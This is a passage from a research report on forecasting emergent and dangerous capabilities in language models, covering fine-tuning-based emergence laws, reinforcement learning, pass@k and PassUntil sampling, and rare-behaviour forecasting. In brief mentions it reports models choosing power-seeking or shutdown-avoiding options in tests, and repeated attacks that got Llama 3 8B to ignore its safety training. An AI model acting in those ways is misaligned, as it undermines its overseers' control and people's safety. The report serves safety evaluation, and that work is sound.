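The test used OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens. With a plain prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or near chance on all four benchmarks throughout training, while the two larger models rose above chance before their training ended. Snell and colleagues could therefore fit the law to the smallest model alone and check the forecast against the larger ones. For each benchmark, they took six to nine checkpoints and fine-tuned each on the full data and on two random subsets of every smaller size. This produced 78 fine-tuned models for MMLU and 189 for CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The fourth benchmark, CommonsenseQA, tests everyday knowledge.

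They counted a forecast as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true point, which they found by fitting a hinge to the plain-prompt scores of all three model sizes.

| Benchmark | Predicted point (nats) | True point (nats) | 90% interval (nats) | Longest successful lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
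| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |

All four forecasts succeeded by this standard, with errors between 0.003 and 0.064 nats. But the true point fell outside the 90 percent interval on two benchmarks. The capability appeared later than the interval on MMLU and earlier on CoLA. Appearing earlier than forecast is worse for a developer who wants a warning.

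The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also large when converted to compute. Snell and colleagues list losses for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which all trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The loss was 1.675 with 13 billion parameters and 1.575 with 34 billion, so lowering it by 0.1 nats took 2.6 times as much compute. If OpenLLaMA followed a similar curve, a forecast for CoLA or CommonsenseQA could be wrong by more than the whole lead and still count as a success. The actual errors were smaller. At the same rate, the CoLA forecast was off by a factor of slightly under 2 in compute, and the CommonsenseQA forecast by about 3 percent.

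To measure the lead, Snell and colleagues withheld the latest checkpoints one at a time, refitting the law each time. They then compared the compute used for the last remaining checkpoint with that used for the first model to show the capability. On MMLU, the forecast still worked with two checkpoints withheld but failed with three. On CommonsenseQA, it failed with only the last checkpoint withheld, when the error rose from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On GSM8K, it failed narrowly with three withheld and succeeded with four, which looks like luck. GSM8K was also slightly easier than the others because three of the small checkpoints were already just past the true point, though they scored under 3 percent.

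These leads are much smaller than the acceleration factors that fine-tuning can reach. On CoLA, fine-tuning on the full training set moved the corner to before the earliest checkpoint, which had seen 10 billion tokens. Judging by the checkpoint sizes, the acceleration factor was at least about 190, but the longest lead at which the CoLA forecast worked was 2.3.

### When the fit breaks

Snell and colleagues refitted the law many more times with parts of the data left out, and published the errors. Of 72 such fits, 26 missed the true point by more than 0.1 nats, many by much more. For comparison, ten times as much compute lowered LLaMA 2's loss by only 0.25 nats.

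The most worrying case comes from using only one of the two random subsets at each data size. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 1.557 nats with the first subset of each pair and 0.035 with the second, although the method, checkpoints and amount of data were the same. The interval did not reveal the problem either, since even the 5th percentile of the error in the bad fit was above 1.6 nats. A developer making a real forecast would not know which of the two draws they had.

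The developer could at least repeat these deletions without knowing the right answer. If removing one checkpoint or a few subsets moves the forecast by a nat, there is little reason to trust it. By this test, the CommonsenseQA forecast would look fragile, even though its error was the smallest of the four. The GSM8K forecast would look fairly solid, with only two misses in 18 fits.

The runs that mattered most differed between tasks. On CoLA, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.634 nats when the second-smallest data size was removed along with the smallest. Engineers would expect this, because the tests closest to use conditions constrain an extrapolation most. The MMLU forecast instead needed the larger subsets. A power law in D generally gave worse forecasts than one in log D. The number of examples used to represent a plain prompt made little difference, as long as it stayed below about ten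 times the real number.

### A second training set and a harder task

Snell and colleagues also used the emergence law to compare two training sets. The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different mixture of text from the first, and its models rose above chance on MMLU at a higher loss. Using only the small checkpoints of each version, the researchers correctly forecast this order, with errors of 0.028 and 0.007 nats. They measured both versions' losses on the same web text, because losses on different training sets are not comparable.

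They then tested a capability that no model in the series had, solving the difficult programming problems in APPS. With a plain prompt, LLaMA 2 solved almost none of them: 0.04 percent with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.16 percent with 70 billion. Fine-tuning shifted the point of emergence here too. The emergence law predicted that models would start to succeed without fine-tuning at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. That corresponds to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 250 to 500 billion. Training a model that size on the same 2 trillion tokens would take 4.6 times the compute of the largest LLaMA 2.

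Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because the LLaMA 2 series stops at 70 billion parameters. Later models write far better code, but they differ in training data and methods, so they do not test the forecast. The interval is also too narrow, because it accounts only for uncertainty in the emergence law. It leaves out uncertainty in the conversion from nats to parameters, which relies on a curve with three adjustable constants that Snell and colleagues fitted to four losses read off a chart. With the resampling method, the interval widens to 225 to 830 billion parameters.

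### What a dangerous capability would add

Dangerous tasks would be harder to forecast than question-and-answer benchmarks in several ways. The first is that suitable fine-tuning data may be harder to get. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its separate validation questions. The models had not seen the validation questions, but they had been trained on many others from the same benchmark. A developer worried about cyberattacks would need a similar stock of solved examples, which may not exist and could itself be dangerous to create.

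Many worrying tasks also require a long chain of different skills. Snell and colleagues expect that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine such skills, and they did not test any agents.

Pretraining loss is a good measure of scale within one series of models but a poor one across developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to rank 18 models from six families on hard reasoning benchmarks. Loss on ordinary web text gave an average rank correlation of only 0.36. They got 0.81 by measuring how well each model predicted expert solutions token by token. The low figure does not undermine the OpenLLaMA results, because the 18 models had also gone through different kinds of training after pretraining and Snell's checkpoints had not. It does suggest that a developer cannot apply a point of emergence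 from someone else's models to its own.

Random variation between training runs adds an error that the published intervals leave out. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs at each size of the Pythia model series, identical except for their random seed. The same capability appeared at different points in different runs, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. Snell and colleagues had one run of each size, so their law describes the checkpoints of one small model, and the "true" points come from one pair of larger models.

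### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less effective

An emergence law assumes that a given amount of fine-tuning data has the same effect on an early checkpoint as on a late one. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found exceptions in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Across their tests, it performed only about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

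They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so a heavily trained model loses more from it, and at some point this loss outweighs the benefit of the extra pretraining.

The acceleration factor used in a forecast would then depend on the checkpoint. Suppose fine-tuning has a factor of 5 at early checkpoints but only 3 at a late one, and the late checkpoint is the first to pass a dangerous task after fine-tuning. A developer who still multiplies that checkpoint's compute by 5 will expect models to pass without fine-tuning later than they actually will.

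It is unclear how often this would matter. OLMo-1B had seen 3,000 tokens per parameter, about 150 times the ratio that makes best use of a compute budget, and Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The OpenLLaMA checkpoints had seen at most about 330 tokens per parameter, and their fine-tuned scores still followed the hinge. In Springer and colleagues' experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, very long pretraining eventually hurt performance on the fine-tuned task itself in two of six datasets, even with a well-chosen learning rate (the size of the steps in which training changes the parameters). In the mathematics and code datasets, the damage was to the model's general grasp of language. A tester checking only whether the model can do the fine-tuned task might not notice this damage.

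The main cause may be the learning rate rather than the amount of pretraining. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the problem to this step. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of its training, sensitivity to small parameter changes was flat until the rate came down, then rose steeply. The loss of general ability from fine-tuning jumped at the same time. The experiments measured what the models forgot, but not how well they learned the new task.

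In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models with various learning-rate schedules and measured their performance after fine-tuning. The model trained at a constant rate ended pretraining with a loss 0.127 nats above the lowest of the others, but after instruction training its average score was 1.1 points above their highest. Judged by pretraining loss, it would count as clearly the weaker model, by more than the 0.1 nats that Snell and colleagues allow for error.

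Using checkpoints from a single run takes the least compute of any part of the method, but the checkpoints usually differ in more than the amount of training. An early checkpoint is usually saved while the learning rate is high, and the final one when it is low. One remedy is to branch off from the main run at each chosen point and finish the branch with a short period of falling learning rate. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, prepared 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, using 5 billion extra tokens for each.

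### Reinforcement learning in place of worked examples

Shen and colleagues wanted the checkpoints so they could apply a different kind of stress, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This can be done without worked solutions, which removes one obstacle to testing dangerous capabilities. It is also now a standard part of training reasoning models, so an emergence law for plain prompts predicts how a model behaves before this training, a state in which developers will seldom release it.

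Their main experiments used chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to a billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning they fitted this equation:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ R₀)

L is again the pretraining loss, R is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score at R₀, and g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in R. The value of g depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T.

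Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning very well, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value with more reinforcement learning. Loss predicted the score before reinforcement learning less reliably. If this pattern held more widely, it would favour stress tests, because results under stress would follow scale more closely than results without it.

But models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and the 1-billion-parameter mathematics model showed the same pattern. Springer and colleagues found the opposite for fine-tuning, but the mathematics model was trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, far fewer than OLMo-1B. The effect of elicitation could well grow during normal training and shrink after extreme training, in which case no constant acceleration factor would cover both.

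The equation is not yet an emergence law. Shen and colleagues fitted it to puzzles of intermediate difficulty and left out the hardest ones, which their models rarely solved and which would matter most to a forecaster. The equation also cannot describe a model with no reinforcement learning, because the logarithm of R falls without limit as R approaches zero. Snell and colleagues avoid that problem by stopping their extrapolation at the handful of examples in the prompt, but reinforcement learning has no equally natural stopping point.

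Reinforcement learning can bring out a capability much earlier in training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 1-billion-parameter model that had seen only 4 billion tokens, raising its GSM8K score from about 2 to about 18 percent. Those figures exclude failed runs. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds produced no improvement, so a tester who tried only once could wrongly conclude that the model was too weak.

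The gain from reinforcement learning also depended on the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning helped less on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Using a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text raised the scores but not the gain. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining raised the gain substantially. A factor measured on one training mixture may therefore be wrong for another, even for models of the same size.

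Reinforcement learning may not work at all on a model with too little relevant pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial reasoning problems, reinforcement learning failed when the pretraining data contained almost no examples of the relevant kind, but worked reliably once they made up more than about 1 percent of the data. A failed attempt to elicit a capability from a small model may therefore reflect a gap in its pretraining data, which a larger model trained on other data might not have. It may also mean only that the small model succeeds too rarely, since reinforcement learning needs at least one correct attempt to reinforce.

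## Repeated sampling to detect a capability while success is still rare

The simplest way to find out whether a small model ever succeeds at a task is to let it try thousands of times. Its answers vary, so a few may be right even if nearly all are wrong. Unlike fine-tuning, repeated sampling doesn't change the model, so it measures a success rate the model already had. In life testing, this is more like testing extra units than raising the temperature.

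### How many attempts turn a zero into a rate

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's success rate is 1 in 10,000, a tester has a 2 percent chance of seeing at least one success in 200 attempts, about 63 percent in 10,000, and about 95 percent in 30,000. For a small success rate p, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

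One success proves that the rate is not zero, but gives a poor estimate of it. As with failures on a test bench, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of successes. Ten successes give the rate to within about a third, and 100 to within about a tenth. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, getting 10 successes takes about 100,000 attempts, and getting 100 takes about a million.

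This is enough to settle the question in the earlier example, where three models failed 200 times each. If their success rates grew from 0.001 to 0.1 percent, 100,000 attempts per model would produce about 1, 10 and 100 successes, and the developer could extend the trend. If all 300,000 attempts failed, the developer could rule that trend out.

Sampling a small model many times takes little compute when the task is short. A model with a billion parameters uses roughly 2 billion FLOP for each token it writes, so 100,000 answers of 500 tokens take about 10^17 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what it took to train the model on 20 billion tokens. If each attempt were instead an agent session of a million tokens, 100,000 attempts would take more compute than the training did.

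Detecting rare successes also requires a very reliable checker. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and the checker wrongly passes one bad answer in 10,000. About ten out of eleven apparent successes would be false. These false successes would be about equally common in models of every size, so they would hide how the true success rate changes with size.

### pass@k and best-of-n sampling

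Researchers usually report repeated sampling as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a benchmark they average this over the problems. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. The tester draws n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

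pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of all groups of k that contain no correct answer. If one of ten answers is correct and k is 5, half of the groups of five include it, and the estimate is 50 percent. Putting the observed rate of 10 percent into the formula for independent attempts gives 41 percent. That method is biased, as Chen and colleagues show, and its estimates are too low on average.

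When c is zero, the estimate is zero for every k, even if the true rate is above zero. The formula also works only for k up to n, because a tester who has drawn 16 answers cannot form a group of 1,000.

The result depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single answer but 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes each answer slightly worse but the set of answers more varied, which helps because pass@k needs only one success. A tester who looks for rare successes at the temperature meant for everyday use may miss them.

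Best-of-n sampling is a different measure because someone must choose one of the sampled answers to submit without knowing which is correct. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems with one answer per problem. With 100 answers per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5 percent of the problems. But when Chen and colleagues submitted the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, the score was only 44.5 percent.

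The gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it can grow with the number of samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers per problem from Llama 3 models on MATH, a set of competition problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.4 percent at 10,000. They also tested three ways of selecting an answer, majority voting and two methods that used a scoring model. Over the same range, the method that gained most went from selecting a correct answer on 40.5 percent of problems to 41.4 percent.

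Pass@k is the right measure for detecting a capability because the tester has the answer key. Whether it also describes use conditions depends on the task. Someone attacking a computer can often see whether an attempt worked, so a low success rate per attempt may be enough. In that case, a checker can substitute for some training compute. But a person following a model's instructions for a long laboratory procedure may not find out which of 10,000 versions is right.

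### PassUntil and a line through rare successes

In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but did not publish the details. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to do the same openly. They proposed that small models which appear to score zero are already improving, but that their success rates, around 1 in 100,000, are too low for ordinary tests to detect.

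In Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, the tester samples answers to a problem until r of them have passed, rather than fixing the number of attempts in advance. The estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the total number of attempts. If r is 2 and the second success comes on attempt 8,000, the estimate is 2/8,000, or 0.025 percent. The number of attempts ranges from a few on easy problems to thousands on hard ones. Hu and colleagues set r at 1 or 2 to save compute, and stopped at 100,000 attempts on most tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval.

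With so few successes, the estimate is noisy and tends to be too high. If success is rare and r is 2, r/K averages about twice the true rate. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove this bias. PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options already passes 25 percent of the time, which hides small improvements.

The second half of the method is an equation for how the success rate P grows with the number of parameters N:

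P = exp(−c × N^(−α))

It follows from what researchers know about loss. The probability of writing a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so −log P is the sum of the losses on those tokens. Loss tends to fall as a power of model size. If it falls towards zero at the same pace for every token, the sum falls in the same way, which gives the equation above. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

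log(−log P) = log c − α × log N

Suppose that −log P, where P is the success rate, falls by a fifth each time the model doubles in size. A success rate of 0.001 percent would rise to 0.01 percent after one doubling, 0.9 percent after four and 4.9 percent after six. On an ordinary test of 200 attempts, the first few models would probably all score zero, and the later ones would seem to have acquired the ability suddenly.

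Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one mostly on code and one on code and other text. They fitted the equation to models of six sizes, from 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and used it to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion parameters.

| Task and model series | Actual rate | Predicted by one line for the whole benchmark | Predicted problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
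| HumanEval, code series | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | 0.05987 |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | 0.04402 |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | 0.00352 |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | 0.003112 |

The best-known prediction, the first one on the right, is 0.05987 against an actual 0.05990, an error of 0.05 percent. Hu and colleagues obtained it by fitting each problem separately instead of using the simple line, because averaging over a benchmark mixes problems at very different stages. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4 to 80 percent between the smallest model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one, while on another the three smallest models never succeeded and the largest of the six reached 0.8 percent. Where a problem had too few successes, they predicted the larger model's loss on the reference answer and converted it into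 a success rate, using the relation between the two on easier problems.

The 0.05 percent error is partly luck, because the same procedure missed by 19 percent on Emoji Movie, where models guess a film from a row of emojis. The simple line was off by about 9 percent on three of the four tests and 21 percent on the other. Any of these errors would be small for an early warning. But the procedure extrapolated only a short way, since the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as the largest model in the fit. That is within the range of leads that Snell and colleagues got from fine-tuning.

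Hu and colleagues also had to clean their test sets, because lucky guesses could have been mistaken for the first signs of an ability. In Emoji Movie, some film titles are common words such as "it", which even a tiny model will eventually write by accident. The team removed these questions because large and small models passed them about equally often.

### Tasks that speed up

The straight line then failed on another group of tasks. In "unnatural in-context learning", a model sees four examples of an odd rule, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and has to apply it to a new case. Hu and colleagues tested eight such tasks with 20 questions each.

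On five of them, log(−log P) fell increasingly fast as models grew instead of following a straight line, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts per question, which left too few points to judge the shape.

Hu and colleagues prove that if a model must get every step of a task right, and each step improves according to the equation, growth slows down relative to the line, because the easy steps soon stop mattering and the slowest one limits progress. The need to get many steps right is a common explanation for sudden abilities, but it would produce the opposite curve.

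They suggest instead that a model may contain more than one "circuit", an internal mechanism that can solve the task. One circuit might rely on memorised patterns and work passably in small models, while another applies the general rule, starts out almost useless and improves faster. If the model's success rate is that of its better circuit, the curve bends towards faster growth at the point where the second overtakes the first. An invented example shows the effect on a forecast:

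| Model size (smallest = 1) | Success rate of circuit A | Success rate of circuit B | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | practically 0 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.01% | practically 0 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 0.002% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 0.28% | 0.15% | 0.28% |
| 16 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 32 | 2.3% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 64 | 4.9% | 25% | 25% |

A developer who has tested the four smallest models sees a perfect straight line and forecasts a success rate of 4.9 percent for the largest. The actual rate is 25 percent. More sampling would not have helped, because circuit A produces nearly all the successes in the small models, and the few from circuit B go unnoticed. The developer would need a way to tell which circuit produced each success. Engineers have the same problem with a part that can fail in two ways.

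The evidence for the two circuits is weak. Hu and colleagues fitted a blend of two circuits to the curves and got a closer match than with one, but the blend has twice as many adjustable constants. They describe their own check as superficial, and they fitted these tasks after the fact rather than predicting them. The curves bend whether or not this explanation is right. A line that fits the small models well may not fit the next model, and here the capability comes sooner than the line forecasts.

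### Trading attempts for model size

PassUntil uses many attempts only to measure how often a single attempt succeeds. A developer can also treat the number of attempts as elicitation effort, like a hint, and ask how large a model would need to be to do in one attempt what a small model does in 1,000.

Brown and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of samples for several models in the same family. The curves had roughly the same shape and slope, and differed mainly in their horizontal position. This means that every model in a family had to multiply its number of samples by about the same factor to go from one given score to another. This is close to the condition in accelerated life testing that stress only rescales time.

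Suppose a small model needs 1,000 samples per problem to solve 10 percent of a benchmark, and a model with ten times the training compute needs 100. If each further tenfold increase in compute also cuts the number of samples by a factor of ten, a model with 1,000 times the compute of the first will solve 10 percent in one attempt. The size of this reduction corresponds to the activation energy in accelerated life testing. The developer has to measure it on at least two models and assume that it stays the same, but accelerated emergence is one reason it might not.

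Brown and colleagues compared the curves but did not use them to forecast a larger model's performance. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted pass@k directly against training compute and used the models trained with less compute to predict pass@k for the one trained with the most. The fitted curves were steeper for larger k, which should make a trend easier to see among small models.

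Repeated sampling does not raise every model's score. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 10,000 samples per problem raised Gemma-2B's score from 0.02 to 7.1 percent. All eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, stayed at zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little code. 10,000 failures on a problem show only that the model's success rate on it is probably below 0.03 percent.

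Some successes may be lucky guesses when the checker looks only at the final answer, as it did for Pythia-160M. This tiny model reached the right answer on 0.27 percent of MATH problems with one sample and 57 percent with 10,000. For a stronger model, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer to GSM8K problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90 percent of them. Of the 15 solutions to the problems that model solved least often, 11 were sound, one was not, and three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. The paper does not report a similar check for Pythia.

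If the finished model will go through reinforcement learning, pass@k is an uncertain guide to the result. Something a model does once in 100 attempts may not become something it does every time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after further training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes cases in which a model improves on single attempts but solves fewer problems within 256 attempts.

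### From a few attempts to many

Sampling 10,000 times per problem is expensive on a large model, so researchers have looked for ways to predict pass@k at large k from a smaller number of samples. Brown and colleagues found that the score c often follows

c = exp(a × k^b)

with a and b both negative. The logarithm of the score then approaches zero as a power of the number of attempts. The fit was good on most tasks but noticeably worse on a set of formal mathematics problems.

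This power law is surprising because the chance of failing all k attempts at a single problem shrinks exponentially. That chance is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so if p is one half, it halves with every attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the power law to wide differences in difficulty between a benchmark's problems. After many attempts, the model has solved the easy problems, and the remaining failures come from a few problems with tiny success rates. For example, if the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law.

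Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the number of very hard problems also follows a power law. This requirement was not met when attackers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to ignore its safety training. They succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

The shape of the curve may therefore come largely from the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people design benchmarks to have a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to the ones with tidy curves. A developer worried about one dangerous task has no such spread, but doesn't need one. If attempts are independent, the developer can calculate the rest of the curve from the success rate for a single attempt.

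For whole benchmarks, estimating the spread of difficulty first and calculating pass@k from it works better than extending the curve by eye or by regression. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes regression for treating the estimates at different k as independent, although they come from the same samples, and as equally precise. The power law may also hold only at values of k too large for the tester to sample. In the paper's tests, regression often predicted that models would solve more than 100 percent of the problems.

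Their alternative assumes that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable constants. They fit it to the raw counts of successes and attempts. They also sample hard problems more, always choosing the problem with the fewest successes so far, because the difference between a success rate of 25 and 75 percent hardly matters after 1,000 attempts. With an average of 1 to 100 samples per problem, this method predicted pass@k up to k = 1,000 better than the earlier methods across the models and datasets they tried. They checked the predictions against 10,000 real samples per problem, so they could not test anything that depends on success rates below 1 in 10,000.

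### What the samples cannot determine

Any such forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and Singh and Singh (September 2026) worked out how much in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. For example, a model might have a 50 percent chance of solving each problem on one benchmark, but always solve half of the problems on another and never solve the rest. With one attempt per problem, it scores 50 percent on both on average, however many problems they contain. With ten attempts, it solves an average of 99.9 percent of the first benchmark and still only half of the second.

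A second attempt per problem would tell these two apart, but it would miss subtler pairs. Singh and Singh prove that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of the success rate p (the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n). These moments determine pass@k up to k = n. For larger k, a range of pass@k values usually fits the data equally well. Adding problems makes the estimates up to k = n more precise, but only more attempts per problem can narrow this range.

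To see how wide the range is in practice, Singh and Singh used the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had released. They calculated what a tester with 16 or 64 attempts per problem could have concluded about the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range left open by 16 attempts | Range left open by 64 attempts |
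|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the top of the range is about 1.5 times the bottom on CodeContests and over 2,600 times on MATH with the larger model. With 64, the uncertainty almost disappears in these four cases, but the calculation assumes an unlimited supply of similar problems, and a real benchmark of about 130 adds ordinary sampling error. Singh and Singh also constructed cases with the same hard problems but different easy ones, and the width of the range at 64 attempts varied more than 10^16-fold among them.

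The beta distribution did reasonably well on three of the four, overstating the unsolved share by between 6 and 43 percent. On GSM8K it predicted 0.001 percent, but the real figure was about 0.2 percent. Nearly all of that 0.2 percent came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000, and a smooth curve fitted to 126 easy problems did not account for it. This forecast overestimated the model's ability, which in a safety test means a false alarm. With a different mix of problems, the forecast can underestimate ability instead.

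Even with 10,000 samples, estimates depend on what is assumed about the problems a model never solved. On CodeContests, the larger Llama model never solved 87 of the 140 problems. If its success rates on those 87 are exactly zero, 71.3 percent of all the problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with 67.8 percent under a common statistical convention that gives each of the 87 a very small chance of being solved. Singh and Singh ask researchers who forecast from a curve to also publish the range that the data alone allow, so that readers can see how much the curve contributes.

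### More queries to the same model

A released model may answer billions of queries a day, while a safety test has hundreds or thousands. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in the test but will certainly appear in use. Forecasting it is like testing a washing machine by running it 16 times a day, because the product stays the same and only the number of uses changes.

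*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that measures, for each test query, the probability, however small, that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For specific answers, the method can calculate this from the model's token probabilities, without sampling. Most of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so the method forecasts how bad the worst query will be as the number of queries grows.

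The forecast fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of queries, where p is the probability that a query produces the behaviour. Statisticians also use this relationship for extreme events. Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 900 queries produces the behaviour 1 time in a million, and the riskiest 1 time in 10,000. The first rate represents the worst query expected among 90, and the second the worst expected among 900. A line through these two points predicts a rate of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 9,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 90,000.

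Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all the test sizes and models they tried. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries underestimated it in 72 percent. They also forecast how often models would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

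The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the later queries came from the same source as the test queries. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, just as a washing machine might meet heavier loads at home than in the laboratory. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics to estimate the chance that some unseen query will exceed a given level of risk. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's method of simulating real use still loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

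Jones and colleagues' equation looks almost the same as the one in PassUntil, since both take the logarithm of a probability twice and fit a line. But Hu and colleagues fit the line against model size, while Jones and colleagues fit it against the number of queries. The slope in Jones and colleagues' equation describes how much queries differ in their effect on one particular model. A larger model would have a different line, which the first model's line does not determine.

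A low success rate can come from refusal as well as from a lack of ability. A small model that solves a programming problem once in 10,000 attempts mostly lacks the ability, but a model that gives dangerous information equally rarely may know it well and usually refuse. A larger model could know more and refuse more reliably, so the measured rate would fall while the capability grew. A developer could fit such a line for every model in a series and track how it changes with training compute, but Jones and colleagues forecast each model's behaviour only from tests of that model.

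## Scaffolding and tools, and their gain measured in training compute

A model that can only write text may fail a task it could do if a scaffold let it search the web, run its own code and read the error messages. To include this gain in a forecast, a developer needs to know how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement.

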